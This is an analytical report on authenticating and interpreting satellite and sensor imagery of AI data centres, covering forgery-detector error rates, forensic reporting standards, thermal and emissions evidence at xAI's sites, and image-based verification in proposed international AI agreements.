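All these rates are for fully synthetic images. No published test gives rates for edited images of data centres, and some of the *GDD* counts suggest that an alarm could be much weaker evidence of forgery there. The linear classifier flagged only 30% of the images from RSPaint, which reworks real scenes much as a forger would, and 12% of the genuine images from OrbitalNet, so it was 2.5 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine image. AIDE was 1.7 times as likely. Co-SPY flagged 58% of the RSPaint fakes and 82% of the genuine OrbitalNet images, so an alarm from it would be slight evidence that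 the image was genuine.

### Several detectors, several images

When AIDE and the linear classifier both raise an alarm, an analyst can multiply their ratios only if one detector's result doesn't make the other's more or less likely, both among genuine images and among fakes. In that case, the combined ratio is 4.4 × 10.3 = 45, which would raise a suspicion of 1 in 100 to 31%.

Suppose instead that AIDE flags every image, genuine or fake, that the linear classifier flags. Then 7% of genuine images and 72% of fakes trigger both detectors, so the combined ratio is still 10.3 and AIDE's alarm adds nothing to the linear classifier's.

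Real detectors are probably somewhere between these extremes. Low-contrast genuine images misled several of the *GDD* detectors, and each of the five missed between 42% and 70% of RSPaint's images, so a clean result from all five is less reassuring than it sounds. Some overlap is to be expected, since all five trained on the same images and take features from either CLIP or DINOv3. The counts for each detector don't show how often two of them were wrong about the same image. An analyst can find out by running both on the same 300 genuine images and the same test forgeries and counting how often both flag the same image. The analyst can then treat the pair as one detector with its own false-alarm and detection rates.

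The same problem arises with several images of one site. If pale, featureless ground at Ajman causes a false alarm from AIDE in one genuine image, it may well do so in the next two. Multiplying the ratios for the three alarms would give 84, when the real figure might be little more than 4.4.

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), a guide from an American working group of forensic examiners, recommends examining a series of images because a forger can alter a single one in ways that a trained examiner may miss. A series gives the examiner more shadows, vehicles and stages of construction to compare, and the forger has to keep them all consistent. Comparing these details adds evidence, whereas running the same detector on more images may not.

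Checking more images also produces more false alarms. If the linear classifier were run on one genuine image of each of the 75 sites in Epoch AI's directory every week, it would produce about 273 false alarms a year at the 7% rate, and 39 at a rate of 1%. A report that mentions the flagged image but not the thousands that passed makes the alarm look far more unusual than it is.

### A forger who has the same detector

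The *GDD* images are public, and so is a trained version of TruFor. A forger can therefore test a picture before releasing it, using the same software the analyst uses or a close copy.

Suppose the forger keeps making new versions of a fake until AIDE passes one. If AIDE had a 79% chance of catching each version, independently of the others, the forger would need about five attempts on average, and ten attempts would be enough 91% of the time. AIDE passes 82% of genuine images from new sources, so a clean result would be about as likely for this forger's picture as for a genuine one, and the analyst would learn almost nothing from it. A forger who could see the score as well as the verdict would probably need fewer attempts.

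An alarm also stops being evidence of forgery, because AIDE would flag only 9% of the pictures from a forger who stopped after ten attempts, compared with 18% of genuine pictures.

SWGDE suggests asking whether anyone had the access, skill, time and software to make the suspected change. A government or a large company usually has all four, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the image is authentic. Keeping the detector private would make the forger's job harder, but the other side in a dispute couldn't check the analyst's work. A partial solution is to let an independent reviewer test the private detector.

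### Which mistake costs more

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the odds. Accusing someone of forgery makes sense only if the chance of forgery is greater than this:

cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed forgery)

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a missed forgery, the probability that an image is fake has to exceed 90% to justify an accusation. If that probability starts at 50%, an alarm from AIDE raises it to 81%, which isn't enough. An alarm from the linear classifier raises it to 91%, but the classifier's error rates aren't known precisely enough to rely on a margin of one percentage point.

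Whom a wrong finding harms depends on what the picture shows. If someone had wrongly dismissed the Memphis photographs as fakes, residents would have lost real evidence of 35 turbines, and xAI would have found it easier to dismiss the next set. If someone had accepted a forged photograph with twenty extra turbines, xAI would have been harmed instead. When a picture appears to show compliance, rejecting a real one harms the company, and accepting a fake harms residents. Between governments, either mistake could start or prevent a formal dispute.

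Asking the provider for the original file does far less harm than a mistaken public accusation. If a wasted request did a fiftieth as much harm as a missed forgery, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of forgery was above about 2%. Even an alarm from AIDE raises the chance above that level when only one image in a hundred is fake. Alarms are therefore much better for choosing which images to investigate further than for supporting a public accusation.

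### What forensic bodies say about wording

Forensic scientists have long had to explain uncertain results to courts, and their rules apply fairly well to detector scores. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), asks experts to compare at least two competing propositions and report how much more probable the findings are under one than under the other. Its illustrative scale calls a likelihood ratio of 2 to 10 "weak support", 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 "strong". On that scale, an alarm from AIDE is weak support for the image being fake, and an alarm from the linear classifier is barely moderate support.

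ENFSI forbids experts to present the likelihood ratio as the probability that a proposition is true, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the earlier example, the linear classifier was about ten times more likely to flag a fake than a genuine image, yet 91% of the images it flagged were genuine. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies to England and Wales, provides a standard paragraph warning readers about this error. The court, which has the other evidence, judges whether the proposition is true. For an image of a data centre, that judgement falls to the editor, official or inspector who has to act on the finding.

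The choice of propositions matters as much as the arithmetic. In one of ENFSI's examples, the police allege that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window, but the laboratory finds only two glass fragments on his clothes, both matching only one of the two panes. ENFSI says it would be misleading to switch to the easier question of whether the fragments came from that pane. An analyst who set out to test whether someone added a turbine to an image would make the same mistake by testing instead whether the whole image is synthetic, just because *GDD* supplies rates for that.

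If the analyst has no data on added turbines, ENFSI allows an estimate from documented experience. An analyst with neither data nor documented experience can't assess the strength of the evidence and should say so. The Forensic Science Regulator also matches the precision of the reported ratio to the data available. An expert with a large, relevant dataset can report a ratio to two significant figures if it is 10 or more. An expert with limited data that others can inspect gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred", and one with experience alone describes the strength in words. Almost any test on images of data centres would currently rely on limited data or experience alone.

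SWGDE likewise rules out numerical probabilities that lack a scientific foundation. It wants reports to state the observed features, the strength of the opinion and the limits of the method, and it requires a second person with comparable training to review the result independently. To reduce bias, examiners should not receive information they don't need. Someone examining the Memphis photographs would need to know which satellite or camera took them, but not that the client was suing xAI.

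SWGDE's technical advice is less useful for satellite images. Its guide says examiners recognise computer-generated images by studying the people in them, including skin, hair and fingers, which a satellite image of a turbine yard doesn't show. The guide also treats authentication as separate from deciding what an image shows, so an examiner who finds that a picture is unaltered still needs to make a separate finding on how many turbines are in it.

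### A sample finding

Suppose a newspaper receives a picture showing 16 turbines at a site with a permit for 15. The figures in this example are invented.

> The analyst compared two propositions: (1) someone added one of the picture's 16 turbines by copying another turbine in it, and (2) nobody has changed the picture's content since capture, apart from the provider's normal processing. The newspaper supplied a compressed copy, and the analyst has not seen the provider's original. The detector flagged the picture at a threshold that the analyst had fixed beforehand. At that threshold it also flagged 3 of 300 genuine images from the same satellite, with matching processing and compression, and 60 of 100 forgeries that the analyst had made by copying a turbine in other genuine images. The shadows and lean of all 16 turbines agree, as they would under either proposition. The alarm is between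 ten and one hundred times more probable if someone copied a turbine than if nobody changed the picture, which is moderate support for proposition 1 over proposition 2. This does not mean that the picture is probably a forgery, which also depends on other evidence. The test forgeries included only copied turbines, so the result does not cover other edits or the date. A forger who had tested the picture against this detector could have changed the odds in either direction. The analyst will revise the finding if the original file or another image from about the same date becomes available. A second analyst examined the picture without knowing the first analyst's conclusion, and agreed.

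The measured rates give a ratio of 60 (60% ÷ 1%). With the least favourable rates consistent with the two tests, about 51% and 2.6%, the ratio would be about 20. Both ratios are between 10 and 100, so the finding gives that range.

If the detector had not flagged the picture, the analyst should write "the detector found no sign of a copied turbine", not "nobody copied a turbine". The Forensic Science Regulator similarly distinguishes between finding none of a material and none being present. The detector missed 40 of the 100 test forgeries and passed 99% of the genuine images, so a clean result would be only about two and a half times as probable for an unaltered picture as for a forged one. That is weak support on ENFSI's scale, and it would be weaker still if the forger had access to the detector.

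## Confirming the scene with other sensors

An unaltered, correctly dated image can still mislead, because the people who control a site can make it look idle when it is busy or ready when it is unfinished. Forensic software can't detect this because the file hasn't been altered. The analyst has to measure something else about the site, preferably something expensive to fake, such as the heat it gives off or the electricity it draws.

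Even when nobody is hiding anything, optical images can leave it unclear whether a data centre is operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an annotated view of the Texas site, shows roofs on buildings 5 to 8 and a substation that looks complete, but Epoch AI had not confirmed that the buildings were operating.

| Source | Finest detail | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
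| Second optical provider | 30 cm | A separate record of the layout and date | Whether the equipment is running |
| Sentinel-1 radar | 10 m | Large structures, at night or through cloud | Small equipment |
| Thermal satellite | 3.5 m | Which parts of the site are warm | What the servers are computing |
| Thermal camera on a drone or aircraft | Single turbines | Which turbines are running | What happened before and after the flight |
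| Night-light satellite | Hundreds of metres | Whether the area is lit | Whether the servers are on |
| Air-pollution satellite | 2 by 4.5 km | Whether a large, dirty gas plant is running | The number of turbines |
| Grid and permit records | None | Power supplied, equipment allowed | What the operator has installed |

### More pictures of the same site

A second optical image is usually the easiest to get. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The second image is a good check for forgery, as it was in the MH17 case, but it reveals little about staging because both satellites photograph the same arranged scene.

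A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records their echoes, which software turns into a picture. The strength of an echo depends on the shape, roughness and electrical properties of whatever the pulse hits (Cannas, Bonettini and colleagues, 2022, *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization*). Radar can confirm that a large building has gone up even when clouds hide it from ordinary cameras. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites are too coarse to show a cooling tower. Commercial radar satellites record much finer detail, but there seems to be no published test of whether analysts can use it to count chillers.

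Images of lights at night are probably the weakest source, because servers don't need lighting and a floodlit building site may well look brighter than a finished data centre.

Aerial photographs can show equipment from the side and in finer detail than satellite images, at a time the client chooses. But the client needs legal access to the airspace, which a foreign government is unlikely to grant.

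### Thermal images

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they can show which machines are running. The thermal images from the Colossus flight showed 33 of the 35 turbines emitting heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025).

Journalists did the most thorough check of such images at xAI's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers Colossus 2. *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, reports that thermal drone images from late January 2026 showed 15 of the site's 27 unpermitted turbines running. The reporter, Evan Simon, told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that he had shown the images to three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, before publishing the count. Emails between xAI's consultants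 and the state regulator confirmed the total of 27, and public records showed that 18 of the turbines had run since November. The regulator didn't dispute the images, but told Floodlight that the turbines "currently operating" were mobile units and didn't need permits.

Images of cooling equipment have had less scrutiny. SynMax, an analytics firm, flew a thermal drone at Abilene and found every heat exchanger on the first two buildings warm. Warm heat exchangers show that something inside is using power, but not which chips are using it or what they are computing. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* therefore goes too far when it calls the finding "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular model of Nvidia chip. SynMax also expects the next two buildings to give off some heat during testing, before they start work.

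The drone images also can't settle when the first two buildings opened or what their capacity is. Crusoe, the site's builder, gave an opening date of 30 September 2025, while a market-data firm gave 31 July. SynMax lists 120 megawatts per building, while Epoch AI had put it at 147. SynMax mentions no outside review of its images, and it has a commercial interest in them, since its *Beyond the Visual* offers customers thermal drone inspections on request.

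SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images from orbit with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in scenes of 16 square kilometres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that these images provide "timestamped proof" that a data centre has started operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. The only computing site it shows is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where SatVu says the image reveals which parts are active. Lagonsin's trade report *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026) attributes these findings to the company and mentions no independent check.

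The Rockdale image is also older than SatVu's publicity suggests. In its press release, SatVu said the image revealed "near-real-time activity". The company released it on 17 December 2025 but had most likely captured it in 2023, before its first satellite failed, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that the company had no satellite in orbit at the time of the release. Its second satellite launched in late March 2026, and SatVu called it operational, according to SpaceNews' *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia*. The images SatVu released on 7 May show energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, and the company doesn't appear to have published one of an AI data centre.

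At a resolution of 3.5 metres, each pixel covers about 12 square metres. The fans of one Omaha cooling tower would fill about five pixels, and those of a chiller with 24 one-metre fans would fill about two. An analyst could probably tell whether a row of towers was warm, but would struggle to count chillers standing side by side. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared and a single satellite can't watch a site continuously, although SatVu advertises round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather".

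### A warm pixel and its causes

Free thermal data is much coarser. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) used NASA measurements of ground temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid. It compared the temperature at each data centre when the centre opened with the average over the preceding months or years. The average rise was about 2°C, with a range of 0.3°C to 9.1°C, and the paper found a rise of 1°C up to 4.5 kilometres away.

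The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, notes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat. Masley, a blogger who has criticised the study, is almost certain that the warming comes entirely from the buildings' surfaces and that any large building would have the same effect.

A rough calculation supports his doubts about waste heat. If a data centre released 100 megawatts of heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres (64 square kilometres), each square metre would receive 1.6 watts, compared with very roughly 200 watts of sunlight averaged over day and night. But a roof wouldn't do much to warm ground that far away either, so other construction nearby or a flaw in the comparison may explain part of the result. Whatever the cause, an inspector shouldn't treat one warm 500-metre pixel as evidence that servers are running.

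### Exhaust gas at Southaven

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure. In the preprint *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) looked for nitrogen dioxide around the Southaven plant with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the United States every hour.

A plume may be too faint to detect in a single pass, so the researchers rotated the cloud-free images to make the wind always blow in the same direction, averaged two weeks of them at a time and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. They calculated the emission rate from the wind speed and the amount of gas in slices across the plume. To check the method, they applied it to seven other power plants that have monitors in their chimneys. It underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied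 their Southaven figures by that factor. This correction raised the average for the period after February 2026 from 489 to 870 kilograms an hour, with an uncertainty of 165.

The first plume appeared in December 2025, which fits records showing that turbines had run since November. A neighbouring power plant emitted about 20 kilograms an hour, far too little to explain the plume.

In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Gauld and colleagues calculate that these would emit about 47 kilograms an hour. The measured emissions were about 19 times higher, so the plant was emitting far more than someone would expect from reading the permit. This doesn't show that permitted turbines were exceeding their limits, because xAI was still relying on temporary ones, and only 14 of the 69 turbines on the site in late July had the controls.

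The method can't confirm compliance, because TEMPO couldn't detect emissions of 47 kilograms an hour. If the plume disappeared, xAI might have installed the controls or switched the turbines off.

### Grid and permit records

Records can supply what no sensor measures, such as how much power a utility has agreed to deliver. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, concludes from satellite images that the substation for xAI's second 150 megawatts at Colossus 1 is complete and that the site therefore has 300 megawatts. The images can show a finished substation, but only the utility can confirm that it is delivering the power. The 300 megawatt figure can't be used to confirm the satellite images, because Cleanview inferred it from them.

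The Mississippi records that Gauld and colleagues used are more detailed. They list every turbine's type, capacity, pollution controls and arrival date, and the capacities add up to 1,771 megawatts. Emissions rose later than installed capacity, which suggests that xAI was running only some of the turbines. An inspector who relied on the list alone would have overestimated how much power the plant was producing. Records like these also depend partly on what the operator reports.

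### Telling AI data centres from others

The Rockdale image also shows that thermal evidence can't reveal what the chips are computing, because a bitcoin mine and an AI data centre both turn electricity into heat.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are sceptical that inspectors could reliably find AI data centres from the outside. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, but were giving their own views. They argue that AI chips aren't physically distinctive and that a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 of them. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Distinctive cooling might reveal an AI site, but they expect a government could disguise it fairly easily. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more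 than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors who looked for data centres would mostly find ones used for other work.

The problem could grow as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold annual gain in computing per watt. At that rate, computing that needed 6 megawatts in 2024 would need about 2.3 megawatts in 2026.

Scher and Thiergart's argument is strong for small, secret sites run by a capable government. It matters less at Abilene or Colossus, where the owners have announced that the site is for AI and the dispute is about its size or its turbines. They say that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation. For international agreements, they would monitor both chips and data centres but rely mainly on tracking the chips.

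### Forged radar images

Forgers can alter radar images too. Many are greyscale pictures that open in ordinary editing software. Cannas, Bonettini and colleagues developed a method for finding areas pasted into Sentinel-1 images.

The satellite's data comes in "products", each a processed scene of about 20,000 by 20,000 pixels. The researchers trained a neural network to extract a noise-like fingerprint from small patches of these scenes, so that patches from the same product have similar fingerprints and patches from different products have different ones. A second step marks the part of an image whose fingerprint doesn't match the rest.

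They tested this on 7,000 forgeries made from products that they hadn't used for training. Half contained material from another product, and half contained material from elsewhere in the same product. The table gives the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that the method correctly marked as changed, divided by the number that were changed, marked or both. A perfect score is 1.

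| What the forger did to the pasted area | From another product | From the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Added random noise (Gaussian) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rotated and resized it | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Added noise resembling radar speckle | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Blurred it (averaging) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The method works well when the forger has edited the pasted area, but does barely better than guessing when the area is an unedited copy from the same product. Detectors for optical images have similar trouble with content from the same sensor.

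These scores are the best among several versions of the method, so a user who had to choose one version in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The pasted areas were also large, with maximum widths of 1.3 to 2.6 kilometres at 10 metres per pixel. Every test image contained a forgery, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. Two of the three techniques for the second step always mark the most compact group of patches they find, so they would mark something even in a genuine image.

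### When agreement between sensors counts

Forging several kinds of image consistently is hard because each kind distorts the same object differently. A chimney that appears to lean away from the satellite in an optical image appears to lean towards it in a radar image, because radar places objects by distance and the top of the chimney is closer to the satellite than its base. A forger who added a turbine would have to get both distortions right, add a plausible heat signature and insert the results into separate archives.

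A forger has to do the extra work only if the other sensors could have recorded the change. A forger who erases one cooling tower from a 30-centimetre image does not need to alter the Sentinel-1 image, which is too coarse to show the tower.

Images that appear independent may also share a source. The Federation of American Scientists took many of its illustrations from Airbus images in Google Earth. Epoch AI published a view of Abilene that came from Airbus through a reseller, and Cleanview's picture of Colossus 1 is also from Airbus. If Airbus's archive were wrong, all three organisations could agree about a site and be wrong. Using different sensors doesn't necessarily solve this, since one European portal distributes both the Sentinel-1 radar images and the Sentinel-2 optical ones.

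Suppose a forger has a one-in-ten chance of getting into any one archive or distributor. If an analyst gets three images from three unconnected archives, the chance that the forger can alter all three in the archives is one in a thousand. If all three images pass through the same distributor, the chance that the forger can alter them there is one in ten. Before counting sources, the analyst should trace each image back to the organisation that recorded it and list everyone who handled it on the way.

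### An example with missing cooling units

Suppose an operator declares ten cooling units, each able to remove 20 megawatts of heat, at a site that draws 180 megawatts when full. An optical image dated 1 September shows only six, which could remove 120 megawatts. The table shows what the analyst would expect to find under each of four explanations.

| Explanation | Provider's original file | Another company's image from the same week | Could the site be drawing 170 MW? |
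|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery: someone erased four units from the copy | Ten units | Ten units | Yes |
| Old image: the real date is earlier | Six units, earlier date | Ten units | Yes |
| Delay: the operator hasn't installed four units | Six units | Six units | Not for long |
| Concealment: four units are out of sight | Six units | Six units | Yes |

The original file is the first thing to check because it is easy to request. If it shows ten units where the copy shows six, someone altered the copy. If its date is earlier than the one in the caption, the caption is wrong. If the original shows six units on the right date but the second company's image shows ten, the first provider may have altered its own archive. The two companies' images have to be from almost the same date, because an operator could install four units in a few weeks.

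If both companies' images show only six of the ten cooling units, the analyst needs the site's electricity use to tell whether the other four are delayed or hidden. A steady 170 megawatts would mean that cooling equipment out of view was removing the rest of the heat. That equipment might be indoors for ordinary engineering reasons, which building plans or an inspection could confirm. A thermal image might also show warm air leaving somewhere unexpected. If the site drew only 60 megawatts, six units would be enough, and delay would be the simplest explanation. The analyst could check this against the supplier's delivery records. If the supplier had delivered all ten units, the analyst would need to find out where the other four went.

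The electricity test needs the manufacturer's capacity figure for the units. Epoch AI's cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, so on its estimate alone, six units might handle 170 megawatts. The test also fails at sites with a lot of spare cooling. At Google's Omaha building, four of the seven towers could remove all the heat that Epoch AI's power figures imply, so the test would not reveal that the other three were missing.

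## What a monitoring arrangement would need

An analyst who finds six cooling units in an image when the operator declared ten can ask for the image provider's original file, another company's image and the site's electricity figures. Those asked can refuse unless a contract, permit or treaty obliges them to help. A monitoring arrangement would create those obligations and specify in advance what happens when the evidence conflicts.

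### Images in proposals for AI agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for how governments could check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI. Six include surveillance by satellite and five include surveillance by aircraft, mainly to find data centres that a government hasn't declared.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list satellite, aerial and infrared imaging among "national technical means", which a country can use without the other side's permission. They expect images to show cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment, and think infrared is especially promising for finding concealed sites. They also mention that building underground or pumping the waste heat into a large body of water could defeat infrared imaging.

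More recent proposals rely less on images. Scher and Thiergart would start by having inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It treats satellite images as one of several "less robust" supplements, which would work best alongside inspections of suspect sites. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also relies mainly on measures inside data centres. One scheme it describes would install verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, to run checks without exposing private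 data.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives images a more modest task that suits them better. It describes them as less precise than inspections but likely to reveal "major discrepancies" between what a country declares and what it has built. A missing data hall would qualify, though a missing cooling tower at Omaha probably wouldn't.

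Wasil and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten, consider how a government might hide a data centre, but not how someone might forge a picture of one. A government looking at pictures from its own spy satellites may not need to worry much about forgery, but it becomes a problem when the government has to convince somebody else, such as an ally, an international body or the accused country. Glaser and Nguyen (2023), in *Citizen-based Monitoring for Peace & Security in the Era of Synthetic Media*, ask how to confirm that satellite images are authentic. They argue that marking synthetic images is easy but leaves some of the main concerns about misinformation unsolved, so ideally all authentic images would carry a mark that survives manipulation, protects private information and works for every common type of media.

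### What governments have agreed

No public agreement or official talks appear to have covered satellite monitoring of AI data centres by November 2026. The closest candidate is the dialogue on "super intelligence" that the United States and China announced in September. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that they hadn't said which incidents would count or what information they would share.

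The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had established an AI dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He didn't mention inspecting or photographing data centres. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive governance of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

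The September 2026 White House accord between the American government and AI companies is voluntary, so it gives nobody an enforceable right to enter a site or demand an image. Anyone designing a monitoring arrangement must therefore look to older agreements on weapons.

### Open Skies and the certified camera

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. Most members were NATO countries or former Warsaw Pact countries, so they had good reason to suspect each other of hiding things or doctoring evidence.

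Members of the treaty had to certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before use, and could examine them on the ground and in a test flight. The finest permitted resolution was 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras and 3 metres for radar. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft again when it arrived and put its own people on board. It could instead require the visitors to use one of its aircraft, with their representatives on board.

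The observed country received a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. A small country without satellites could therefore study the same images as the United States. If the observing or observed country had later published a doctored version, many governments could have compared it with their own copies.

Some of this is harder with satellites, because nobody can ride along to watch the sensor and inspectors can't examine it again once it is in orbit. They would have to certify the camera and its software before launch, then rely on digital signatures. Agreeing on digital equipment can be difficult even when inspectors can still examine it. In 2018 the United States at first refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital sensors, although it soon reversed that decision.

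Flights under the Open Skies Treaty would still suit large data centres in some respects, since 30-centimetre images are sharp enough to count turbines and cooling towers. But the observing country had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. An operator couldn't remove a data hall in that time, but it could switch off turbines or cover them. The treaty also bound only governments, so a private owner could put its cooling equipment under a roof. Finally, members could withdraw, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia in 2021, which ended the flights between them.

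### The IAEA's satellite images and signing cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that the agency routinely uses satellite images to assess what governments declare and to plan inspections. It buys images from several commercial providers, which makes it less dependent on any one company or country. If an image contradicts a declaration, the agency can ask the government for an explanation and seek access to the site, so it doesn't need to prove a violation from the image alone.

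The IAEA also installs surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities. Newer cameras digitally sign their images inside a housing designed to show whether anyone has opened it. To replace an image undetected on its way to the IAEA, a plant operator would therefore have to forge the signature without the signing key. Baker and colleagues suggest similar cameras for AI data centres, to show whether anyone has moved the chips or interfered with other monitoring equipment. Inspectors would check the cameras on site.

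A camera pointed at an outdoor cooling yard could usefully supplement satellite images by recording every unit that arrives between two satellite passes, and companies might object to it less than to a camera among the servers. Digital signatures could protect the recordings from alteration, but they can't stop someone from blocking the view or withholding the recordings. From February 2021 Iran withheld recordings made by IAEA cameras at some of its nuclear facilities, and in June 2022 it ordered the removal of 27 cameras.

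Private ownership does not rule out inspection, since the IAEA inspects many nuclear plants run by companies. Their governments accepted inspections by treaty and required the companies to cooperate. AI companies have no comparable duty, so an agreement would need national laws to create one. The comparison is weaker for measurement, because inspectors can account for uranium by weighing and sampling it, while a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

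### Limits that an image can test

No agreed standard exists for monitoring data centres with images, but the cases at Memphis, Ajman and Omaha suggest what one would need to include.

The parties should first write their limits in terms of things people can count or measure from above. Suppose an agreement limits a site to 400 megawatts of IT power. Given Epoch AI's reported margin of error, and assuming errors are equally likely in both directions, an analyst would need an estimate of about 560 megawatts (1.4 times the limit) to be 90% confident that the site exceeded it. A limit of 15 turbines, or a declared list of cooling units with their positions, would be much easier to check. The operator would have to report any change to the list before making it.

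Images have to be frequent enough to catch a violation before it ends. If someone brings in extra turbines for ten days, one image every 30 days has a one-in-three chance of showing them. Clouds lower the chance further. If half of all attempts fail because of cloud, a weekly attempt would catch the turbines about 61% of the time, and an attempt every two days about 97%. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because cloudy days tend to come together. For a data hall that takes a year to build, one clear image a month would be plenty.

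The dates should also be unpredictable, because satellite orbits are public and an operator can work out when a particular satellite will pass. Preparing is harder when any of several satellites might take a picture. Glaser and Nguyen mention planned constellations that could revisit a place every 20 minutes, which would make hiding outdoor equipment between passes impractical.

A resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel is a reasonable standard for everything except chiller fans. The agreement should specify the resolution at which the sensor recorded the image, because a supplier can use AI to make a coarser image look sharper.

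The arrangement should also limit the viewing angle, because an image can meet the resolution standard and still fail to show the equipment in dispute. If a satellite is 45° above the horizon, a hall 15 metres high hides a strip of ground 15 metres wide on its far side, where an operator might well have a row of generators. With the satellite at 70°, the hidden strip is about 5.5 metres wide.

### Independent sources and preserved originals

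At least two independent sources should photograph each site, because a forger or a government may be able to alter one company's archive. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might want to choose a provider from its own country. If the two providers' images conflicted, neither side would have much reason to accept the other's. A third provider, from a country that both sides accept, could help settle the dispute. The three should use separate distributors as well as separate satellites.

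Satellites launched after a certain date should digitally sign each image beside the sensor, so that users can detect any change made before it reaches them. For older satellites, an agreement would have to accept signatures added at the ground station. Survey aircraft could start signing images beside the sensor sooner than satellites because engineers can modify them between flights.

The provider should keep the earliest version it has of each image, with the signature and a record of every processing step. In the MH17 dispute, Russia said it hadn't kept the imagery of the field. To avoid a repeat, an agreement could require providers to keep originals while it is in force and for several years afterwards. The agreement should treat a missing original as a breach by the provider, even if nobody can prove that the image was false.

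### Tests and agreed error rates

Before anyone uses a forgery detector in a dispute, the parties need to know how it performs on images of data centres. To test it, they would need a shared collection of genuine and forged images, like the one suggested earlier for a single analyst but covering every participating satellite. Glaser and Nguyen warn that detection software is likely to make many errors when there are few representative images of a type of site, and that the people being monitored may try to deceive it.

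Each side could make forgeries for the other side's analysts to find, which would give both some confidence that the test wasn't designed to favour one of them. The two sides should publish part of the collection so that outsiders can check the results, and keep the rest secret so that a forger can't practise on it. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for verification technology in general, with some details open to public scrutiny and others confidential. The collection would need new forgeries whenever image generators improved noticeably.

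The parties should agree on acceptable rates of false alarms and missed fakes. If two providers each photographed the same 75 sites once a week, they would produce 7,800 images a year. With a false alarm rate of 1%, analysts would investigate about 78 genuine images a year. That would be manageable if each alarm led only to a request for the original file.

Requiring both providers' images to raise an alarm in the same week would reduce investigations to fewer than one a year, if their errors were independent. But it would also let a forger avoid suspicion by altering only one image. Following up every alarm privately would be better. The agreement should also set a maximum miss rate for each kind of edit, since a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every edit.

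### Keys and archives when states distrust each other

A signature is useful only if the person checking it trusts whoever controls the private key. If an American company held the only key, China might suspect the American government of obtaining it, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese company.

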